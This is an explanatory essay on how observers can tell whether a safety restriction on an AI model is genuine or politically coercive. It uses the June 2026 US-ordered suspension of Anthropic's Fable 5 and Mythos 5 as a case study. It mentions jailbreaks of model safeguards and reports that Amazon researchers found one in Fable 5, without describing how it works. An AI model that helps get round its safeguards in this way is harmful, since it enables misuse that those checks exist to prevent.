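# When a safety restriction on an AI model looks like political coercion

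## What it means to withdraw an AI model, and who can do it

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) traced the shutdown to the US Commerce Department, which had used national-security export controls to bar foreigners from both models. Officials pointed to a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic called minor. Observers disagreed about whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a company it had already fallen out with.

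The same disagreement can follow any restriction on an AI model whose stated reason is safety. The company that built the model, or the company's home government, may be guarding against a real danger. It may also want to gain a commercial advantage or to pressure someone. Customers and foreign governments see much the same thing in each case: a service that has stopped and a short statement explaining why.

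### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Most leading developers keep that file on servers they own or rent. Customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a contract-checking tool sends the text of a contract and a key identifying the account over the internet to the developer's server, which checks the key, runs the model and returns an answer. The firm behind the tool is a deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model someone else runs, and it never holds a copy of the model.

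An operator can end access to a model in minutes by changing a setting so that its servers refuse requests for that model, or from a particular account. Every product that depends on that access fails at its next request. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had pulled both models within hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how some businesses lost the model in the middle of a task. It adds that firms' continuity plans had covered a supplier breaking down, but not a supplier being legally required to close a working service.

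Open-weight models are harder to withdraw, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A host can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Openness ranges from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to full publication of weights, code and data, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the main dividing line at the release of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, adds that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users,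 but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

Nobody can recall open weights once they are on a customer's servers, which worries safety officers but attracts customers who fear being cut off. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones; in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind. Open weights also protect customers only partly, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later generations. Customers could keep using the version they have, but it will become outdated.

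### Kinds of restriction

Withholding means not releasing a finished model, or releasing it only to chosen users. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, which it published in stages while sharing it with selected partners. Withdrawal means ending access to a model that people already use. Withholding a model disrupts no existing products, because nobody has built on it yet, but most outsiders can't test the claim that it is dangerous. When a model is withdrawn, deployers lose a working part of their product, but they and independent testers have at least had access to the model. In June they had only three days between Fable 5's launch and the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

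A limit by region or nationality keeps the model running but closes it to some users. A regional limit is easier to enforce because a company can usually estimate where a request comes from but seldom knows the user's citizenship. The June order was written as a nationality limit, but it led to a worldwide withdrawal because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by citizenship. Anyone who judged the order only by its effect would have thought it broader than the text Anthropic described.

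Limits on use let people keep using a model, but not for certain purposes. A developer can write these limits into its contracts, or build them into the model and the filters around it so that the system refuses some requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what those safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was about the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such restrictions attract less notice than a shutdown, but they can still be contentious in daily use. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

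### Who decides

The developer has the most direct control over a model, since its staff operate the servers. Its reasons for withdrawing it may include fear of misuse, legal liability, a shortage of computing power, or a wish to keep a rival from studying its product.

A developer's home government can order it to restrict a model, or ask it to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If Anthropic had agreed, the public might have thought the company was postponing the launch for its own reasons. Because a successful request can leave no trace, some restrictions that look like a developer's own decision may have started with a government request.

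The remaining group is suppliers, which includes cloud companies that rent out servers and platforms that distribute models or apps. They can withdraw products made by others, since a cloud company can shut down a service that runs on its servers and a download site can delete a model it hosts. Foreign customers have noticed this risk. RUSI cites Microsoft's published commitments to Europe, which include a promise to challenge in court any government order to suspend its services there.

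These parties influence one another, so knowing who announced a withdrawal does little to establish who caused it. In June the warning about Fable reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Commerce Department then wrote the letter, and Anthropic's staff turned the models off.

### The export-control terms

The American government almost certainly relied on export controls in this case. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. When the regulations require a licence, the exporter must get the government's permission before making the transfer. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. The definition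 also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export and treated as an export to that person's home country. Commerce ordinarily creates a new licence requirement by publishing a rule and inviting comments, but it can impose one on a single company immediately by sending an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to firms exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not make them public.

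Hosted AI fits these categories badly. When someone in Paris uses a model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only the model's answers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would therefore miss ordinary customers but cover the developer's own foreign employees. Whether remote use counts as an export is unsettled. American law had not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the law to cover remote use. A January 2025 rule had controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

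### Chokepoints and coercion

Political scientists had a theory of this kind of power before anyone applied it to AI. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the observation that a few hubs tend to end up carrying most of the traffic in global networks, because each new member gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions, began as a cooperative meant to replace the telegram and the telex, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions. Businesses build such hubs for efficiency, but the hubs also give leverage to the states that have authority over them.

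A state can watch what passes through a network hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a position in a network from which one party can cut others off. To hold one, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies had both in the case of SWIFT, so together they could monitor and exclude. For internet communications, the United States could compel companies to hand over information but lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

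Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now fits this template, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure they run on. They call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", because their governments and firms rely, to varying degrees, on frontier models controlled from abroad. The analogy with SWIFT holds technically, since whoever hosts a model can both record its use and cut off access. It is weaker legally, because the doubt about remote access makes it uncertain whether the US government has the domestic institutions that the theory requires. The availability of substitutes also weakens it. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and good open-weight models bring AI somewhat closer to that category.

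Coercion is using control over something others need to make them change their conduct. It therefore involves a demand, and holding or even closing a chokepoint is not enough. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) similarly describes the aim of weaponizing interdependence as a bargaining advantage. By the government's account, it demanded in June that Anthropic fix the vulnerability or pull the model. Customers abroad lost access, but no one asked anything of them. RUSI accordingly speaks of Washington's willingness to use economic coercion at home, against one of its own companies, with foreign users as bystanders.

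A restriction can come with a demand and still be proper. A health inspector who closes a restaurant until the owner deals with the rats is using control to change conduct, and few people object. Foreign customers worry about demands unrelated to the danger, such as closing the restaurant until the owner changes his vote. AI restrictions are hard to judge largely because outsiders may not know what the demand was.

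### Legitimacy

People put up with the health inspector partly because they think the inspector has the right to inspect. Sociologists call this belief legitimacy, and the standard definition is Mark Suchman's from 1995, a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a social system of norms and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" because the word blurs legitimacy with status and reputation. A restriction on an AI model is legitimate in this sense if the people affected believe that the right body made the decision, fairly and for proper reasons. Because legitimacy is a belief, it can differ from whether the restriction is justified, and people may see a well-founded shutdown as a power play or accept a groundless one without complaint.

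Deephouse and colleagues also replace the choice between legitimate and illegitimate with four states. An organisation may be accepted, when nobody thinks to question it; proper, when someone has examined and approved it; debated; or illegitimate. They cite an older distinction between performance challenges, in which critics argue that a body is failing at its proper task, and values challenges, in which they dispute the task itself. Anthropic's objection in June was a performance challenge. The company obeyed the order and repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but insisted on a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. A foreign ministry that denies Washington any right to decide which software its country's hospitals may run is making a values challenge, and better technical evidence would not answer it.

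Procedural justice, a field associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, studies what makes people regard a decision as fair. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler separates the quality of decision-making from the quality of treatment. Quality of decision-making covers voice, meaning that those affected get a hearing, and neutrality, meaning that the decider applies the same standard to everyone. Quality of treatment covers respect and trust, including trust that the authority means well. An unexplained letter that takes effect the same evening gives those affected little voice, whatever its grounds. However, this research deals with how individuals judge those in authority over them, so applying its results to companies and governments requires a further assumption.

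### Why the motive is hard to read from outside

Outsiders cannot observe whether a restriction is neutral and well intentioned, most obviously because of secrecy. The government did not publish its June letter, and Anthropic, which received it, said it gave no specific details of the security concern. An executive order from earlier that month provides for voluntary government previews of new models above a classified threshold. Such secrecy may be innocent, since publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. But it can equally hide a weak case, so secrecy alone is not strong evidence either way. Just Security suggests that the government could disclose the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models share it.

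Even full disclosure might not settle the matter, because motives can be mixed. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, whereas a restriction with mixed motives does serve safety but also benefits the party imposing it. For example, a developer that reserves a powerful model for vetted users reduces misuse and also advertises the model's power. When Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group, some observers thought it was a publicity stunt. RUSI notes that rhetoric aimed at investors has long coexisted with sincere fear of catastrophe within AI companies, and that being one of the government's trusted partners may be worth money.

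A single act can fit several explanations. The June order named one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This is selective application, which means restricting one firm, country or model while leaving comparable ones alone. To critics it looked like a grudge, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. But the order would look the same if officials had seen a serious jailbreak demonstrated on only one model and had acted, as the government's defenders maintain, after the developer refused to fix it. Just Security suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private letters to one company at a time, which single out the recipient whatever the motive.

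## Theory: inferring the motive behind a restriction

An act that fits two explanations may still fit one of them better. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which such a difference should shift an observer's belief. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, set out the version that compares two hypotheses. With safety and coercion as the hypotheses, it becomes:

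P(safety | clue) / P(coercion | clue) = [P(safety) / P(coercion)] × [P(clue | safety) / P(clue | coercion)]

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". The first bracket is the observer's odds before seeing the clue. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the clue if the decider was really worried about danger, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger was a pretext for pressure. Multiplying the two gives the observer's new odds. Odds of 1:3 that the motive was safety mean a 25% chance.

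### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government suspends one company's model abroad and cites a security flaw. An observer with no leaning either way starts at odds of 1:1.

The observer then notices that comparable models from other companies are still running. A government worried about the flaw might leave them running in 20% of cases, perhaps because it had tested only one model. A government that wanted to pressure one company might do so in 60%. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, so the odds fall to 1:3 and the probability that the motive is safety falls to 25%.

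Some weeks later the company repairs the flaw and the government lifts the suspension. Suppose this happens in 60% of sincere cases and 30% of coercive ones, since a coercer would often find a reason to keep the suspension in place. The likelihood ratio is 2:1 in favour of safety. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1:3 by 2:1 gives 2:3, or a 40% probability that the motive was safety.

The observer leans slightly towards coercion, but changing one estimate can reverse that conclusion. An observer who accepts Just Security's point about single-company letters would expect sincere governments to apply restrictions selectively more often. Raising the probability that they do so from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the probability of a sincere motive from 40% to 57%. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

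These frequencies are judgments, because nobody has a large collection of AI restrictions with known motives from which to calculate them. Writing them down still helps show where people disagree. Someone who distrusts the June order and someone who defends it probably differ over how often an honest regulator would single out one firm, and they can look into that.

### What doubt does to the next warning

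An observer who finishes one case 40% confident that the government was sincere will probably carry some of that doubt into the next. Suppose the same government later warns an ally about a different model, asks it to cut off access, and supplies evidence that is three times as likely if the warning is sincere as if it is not. An ally that began at 80%, or odds of 4:1, moves to 12:1, which is 92%. An ally that began at 40%, or 2:3, moves only to 2:1, which is 67%.

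Suppose both allies comply only if they are more than 75% confident that the motive is safety. After reading the same file, the trusting ally complies and the doubtful one does not. The trusting ally was already above 75% before reading it. The doubtful ally would need evidence that is 4.5 times as likely if the motive is safety as if it is not to reach that threshold.

The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let K be the harm from obeying a sham warning and L the harm from ignoring a real one. Obeying makes sense when the probability that the warning is sincere exceeds K / (K + L). A threshold of 75% thus implies that obeying a sham warning would do three times as much harm as ignoring a real one. K is high for a health service that would lose its diagnostic software, while L is so large for a warning about help with biological weapons that even a sceptic should act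 on it. A government that has lost trust can lower K, for instance by asking for a two-week pause instead of a permanent ban.

The calculation may understate the damage, because it assumes that both allies read the evidence the same way. An ally that suspects fabrication might think the file only one and a half times as likely if the motive was safety, and would then put the probability of that motive at only 50%. On the other hand, the calculation also assumes that motives persist from one case to the next. Patell and Guest (2026) call the failure of this assumption the type-shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI. A state's intentions can change because different people take office or because the same people adopt new aims. Reasons to doubt or trust one administration are therefore only partial evidence about its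 successor.

Doubts about a government can also spread to companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power. Readers with that view would discount a developer's own warning because of something the US government had done. How strongly people react in practice has to be learned from studies of compliance after real breaches of trust.

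### Rival motives and visible costs

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, which holds that people believe less strongly in one possible cause of an event when they learn of another plausible cause. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010), a review of this research, gives the example of someone who finds the lawn wet and assumes a new sprinkler watered it, then reads that it rained overnight. The sprinkler could still have run, but there is less reason to think it did because rain also explains the wet grass. Similarly, learning that a government was already in a dispute with an AI company weakens the belief that it restricted the company's model because the model was dangerous, even though the dispute does not make the model safer.

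Another invented example shows how far the weakening should go. Suppose that in any given month a model has a 30% chance of posing a serious danger, and officials have an independent 30% chance of holding a grudge against its developer. Either one is enough to cause a restriction, and nothing else causes one. The chance that at least one is present is 51%, so a restriction raises the probability of danger from 30% to 59%. If the observer then learns for certain that officials hold a grudge, the probability of danger falls back to 30%.

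Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting level "explaining away" and use "discounting" for a fall below it. Experiments have found both. With these numbers, hearing of the grudge does not justify concluding that the model is less dangerous than one thought before the restriction.

According to their review, the right amount of discounting depends on how common each cause is, whether it is sufficient by itself, whether the causes are independent, and how many there are. Sufficiency matters a great deal for AI restrictions. If government lawyers insist on a genuine security finding, a grudge is never enough by itself. The restriction then already shows that such a finding exists, so news of the grudge should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Independence is also doubtful, because a company that takes risks with its safeguards may well be one that quarrels with its government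 about safety. The quarrel and the danger would then tend to occur together.

People do not always discount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe an earlier review by McClure, who found that many experiments had asked for answers on a single scale, with the person at one end and the situation at the other. Participants who moved towards one cause had to move away from the other, and much of the apparent discounting disappeared when researchers removed this constraint. A poll that asks whether a shutdown was "about safety or about politics" has the same flaw. Self-interest also affects discounting. Khemlani and Oppenheimer mention authors who blame a bad review on the reviewer's bias, which protects their self-esteem. A company whose safeguards have failed can find similar comfort in blaming politics.

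Kelley's augmentation principle works in the opposite direction. A cause becomes more believable when someone acts on it despite a visible disadvantage or obstacle. An observer would therefore infer that a government had some strong reason for suspending a model its own agencies rely on. Earlier studies had given inconsistent results, so Anderson ran an experiment. Participants were most certain of a cause under augmentation, less certain when it stood alone, and least certain when a rival cause was present. The experiment measured how certain they felt but did not test whether they were right.

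However, a government's strong reason for a restriction may not be a good one. A government determined to punish a company might also accept serious drawbacks, so an observer has to ask which drawbacks a coercive government would not accept.

### Costly signals

Economists call an act a costly signal when it is believable because someone with other motives would not accept the losses it involves. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a signal is believable, using a model in which employers cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2. Education at level y costs the first group y and the second y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level y\* and 1 to everyone else.

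Members of the less productive group will skip education if 1 is greater than 2 − y\*. Members of the more productive group will get it if 2 − y\*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any y\* between 1 and 2. If y\* is 1.5, education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Employers can then tell the groups apart by their education, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

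Accepting a large loss is evidence of a good motive only if the loss would be smaller for someone who has that motive. A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales whether it fears misuse or wants publicity, so lost revenue is a rather poor way to tell the two apart. Letting independent experts examine the evidence for a restriction works better, because it does little harm to a sincere decision-maker but could ruin one who has no evidence. Imposing the same limits on a politically favoured company also works, because anyone using the restriction to help that company would defeat their own purpose.

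Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, such as age, which they cannot alter. In an AI restriction, the decider's history with the restricted company is somewhat like an index. The decider may compete with the company, or may have been in a public dispute with it before the danger came up. It cannot change that history, but the history shows only that the decider could have had another motive.

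Unlike employers in Spence's hiring model, who eventually learn how good each recruit is and correct their beliefs, outsiders may never learn whether a restricted model was dangerous. They would see no disaster if the model was harmless, and also none if the restriction worked. A mistaken idea of what sincerity looks like can therefore last a long time. Spence's arithmetic also allows y\* to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and the higher levels cost productive workers more without giving employers any more information. A suspicious public can similarly demand more proof than it needs from an honest regulator.

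Political scientists adapted the idea to relations between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sunk costs from tied hands. A leader incurs sunk costs at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, whereas a leader with tied hands will suffer later for failing to follow through. A developer that delays a launch to pay for months of outside testing incurs a sunk cost. A government that publicly promises to restore access once a specific repair is made ties its hands, provided somebody would punish it for breaking its word.

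*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types to Fearon's two by separating when the sender incurs a cost from whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Installment costs are future costs that the sender incurs whatever it does later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base or, for AI, the budget of a standing review panel. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a government might deposit compensation for customers who lose access to a model and get the deposit back if it restores access on the promised date.

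In Quek's experiments, high-cost signals of every type improved credibility. Low-cost signals did no better than costless ones, except for reducible costs, which helped even when small. This suggests that token sacrifices usually don't make a sender more credible. But Quek tested whether people believed a sender was committed to act, and they may judge a sender's motives differently.

Audiences also differ in how they judge the same signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals worked on leaders and on the public. How credible a leader found them depended on that leader's foreign-policy outlook, not on military or political experience. In terms of Bayes' rule, observers assign different likelihood ratios to the same act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that applied the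 four types of cost to AI, warns that companies may assess a signal's cost differently from governments, and that officials without the right context may misread it.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of governments tying their hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s and argues that states in practice prefer to stay flexible. A security agency has an honest reason to prefer flexibility. If it promised to restore a model after one repair and then found a second flaw, it would have to break its promise or release something it thought dangerous. A refusal to name firm conditions for lifting a restriction therefore counts only slightly against the restriction.

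### Bootleggers and Baptists

A restriction can have both a safety motive and a coercive one, so evidence for one doesn't always count against the other. Much regulation serves a public purpose and a private interest together. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its name from laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators were also content, because the rule was easy to administer.

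Yandle went further in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999), arguing that durable social regulation needs both groups because neither a moral case nor money alone will carry a rule through politics. On this view, finding someone who profits from an AI restriction is weak evidence about whether the danger is real, because nearly every lasting restriction would have such a person behind it. Yandle's well-chosen stories establish that the combination occurs, but he doesn't count the regulations that succeeded without a bootlegger, so "nearly every" may be too strong.

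One example is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court rulings and federal agencies closed more than five million acres of public forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the bird. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the timber shortage drove up lumber prices, and its earnings for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million. The restrictions gave environmentalists more protected habitat and the company a windfall, so the question of whether they were "really" about owls or profits would not have a useful answer.

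Yandle advises reading the details of a rule. Bootleggers would not have backed a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking. The 1977 amendments to the US clean-air law required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. That pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who might otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the west. Yandle lists exemptions for existing plants, tougher limits for newcomers and compulsory technologies as signs that moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit have both shaped a rule. The AI equivalent would be a safety rule that exempts models already on the market or requires a safeguard that only one developer has.

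The stated reason for a restriction is less revealing. Yandle describes corn growers who defended an ethanol subsidy by pointing to climate change, and calls such groups bootleggers in Baptist costumes. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by a later regulatory economist, reviews the theory against experience in several US administrations. It finds the pattern in all of them, but the moral arguments that won varied a lot with who was in office. So whether officials cite safety, national security or competition may reflect current politics more than their actual reasons.

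Mixed motives are easier to analyze if an observer replaces "safety or politics?" with two questions, whether the decider would have imposed the restriction with nothing to gain and whether it would have done so without any danger. If both answers are yes, either motive would have been enough. Both answers can also be no, meaning neither motive was enough alone, as when officials notice a real danger only because they are looking for a reason to act. Observers also need different information depending on what they must decide. A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model mainly needs to know if the danger exists, while a ministry deciding whether to rely on a foreign supplier for ten years needs to know what else might lead to a cutoff.

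### Where the method can mislead

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are independent once the motive is fixed, and clues about AI restrictions often share a cause. Suppose an order names one company, arrives in an unpublished letter and takes effect the same day. An observer who starts at even odds and counts each of these features as 1:3 against a safety motive will end at 1:27, or less than 4%. But all three follow from the use of an is-informed letter. If the choice of that instrument is the only real clue, the probability of a safety motive should be 25%. Both critics and defenders of a restriction can reach near-certainty on very little evidence by counting related features of a single procedure as separate clues.

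A deliberate coercer will also learn which features reassure people and copy them. In the worked example, lifting the suspension after a repair favoured safety by 2:1. If coercers start to arrange such endings as often as sincere governments do, the ratio becomes 1:1 and the observer's estimate stays at 25%. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, reaches a related result for troop movements. Models in which a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands rule out bluffing. Real mobilisation does both, because it costs money and improves the chances of winning, and Slantchev shows that this makes bluffing possible. An AI restriction is similar, because a government that accepts losses by cutting off a model also gains bargaining power.

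Patell and Guest describe a longer-term version of the same problem. A commitment is convincing only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, that state can feign restraint until it is much stronger and then break its word. They are writing about AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, a far greater danger than a suspended software service, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. A government's good behavior while foreign customers can easily replace a model is weak evidence of how it will behave once whole public services depend on that model.

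A coercer can imitate a safety motive only up to a point. If it restores access after a technical repair, it gives up its leverage, unless it obtained some other concession in private. The most informative clues are therefore those that a coercer could copy only by giving up what it wanted.

Secrecy is harder to weigh because it can be innocent. CSET notes a general tension between being open enough to send a clear signal and protecting security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of sincere governments would publish evidence that others could check, and only a tenth of coercive ones would. If an observer starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, publication raises the probability that the motive is safety to 83%, while silence lowers it to 36%. Now suppose the danger is a working jailbreak, which only a tenth of sincere governments would describe in public. Silence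 is then equally likely under either motive, so the observer learns nothing from it. How much an observer can infer from silence therefore depends on the kind of danger, which outsiders may not know.

### Observable clues

Courts use versions of several of these clues when they test for pretext. Each one shifts the odds and none settles the matter.

- Selective application points towards coercion or favouritism, especially if outsiders can confirm that the models left alone are equally dangerous. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable without any jailbreak. That would make the choice of target harder to explain by those flaws alone, though it leaves open what else Fable could do once someone had got past its safeguards.
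- Disclosed evidence points towards safety if independent experts can check it and it would have embarrassed the decider had it been weak. Silence points weakly towards coercion, and hardly at all when publication would help attackers.
- Breadth that matches the stated risk points towards safety. A restriction that goes well beyond the risk, or misses users who pose the same risk, points towards another purpose. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic called the June action disproportionate. Excess breadth can also have a dull explanation, since Yandle observed that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are cheaper to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.
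- A gain for the decider or its allies points towards a mixed motive, and does not show that the danger is false. It weighs more if the details of the restriction follow the gain more closely than they follow the danger.
- A cost to the decider points towards safety if a coercer would have found it harder to bear, as when a government restricts a company it favours. A cost that anyone would have paid shows determination and little else.
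- Conditions for lifting point towards safety if the decider states them early, ties them to the danger and keeps to them. Conditions that change after the company has met them, or that concern some unrelated dispute, point strongly towards coercion.

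## Case: the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Outsiders know more about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than about most AI restrictions. Reporters obtained the government's letters, a senior official answered questions about them in Congress, and Anthropic published its own tests of the disputed finding. The motive is still disputed, partly because officials were worried about more than one danger.

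### Before the launch

Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme started with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon, and then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

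For the next expansion, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic took several days to name the additions and that the administration began to consider export controls. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off the telecoms firm quickly once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

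On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The scheme would let developers give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The NSA's director would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which were powerful enough to be covered. The section that set up the scheme also stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Fable launched a week after the order was signed, before the scheme existed, so Anthropic had no agreed procedure to follow.

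### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. People close to the company have said that it told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, and that officials helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

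Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

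Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much time Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. Even if the call came at 1 p.m., the Commerce Department's letter arrived more than four hours later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case to officials by phone but did not persuade them. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

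In a signed letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (the article also ran in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that he cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models (the article ran in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The reports are compatible, since Lutnick named a danger but apparently did not give the facts behind his concern.

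Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. The tone had changed by 19 June, when Trump said in an interview that he did not see Anthropic as a national-security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

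### Restoration and its terms

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to an attached list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

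The department gave its reasons in general terms. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted, and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the release he was allowing. He also said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The German broadcaster DW, citing the final letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and to cooperate with the government.

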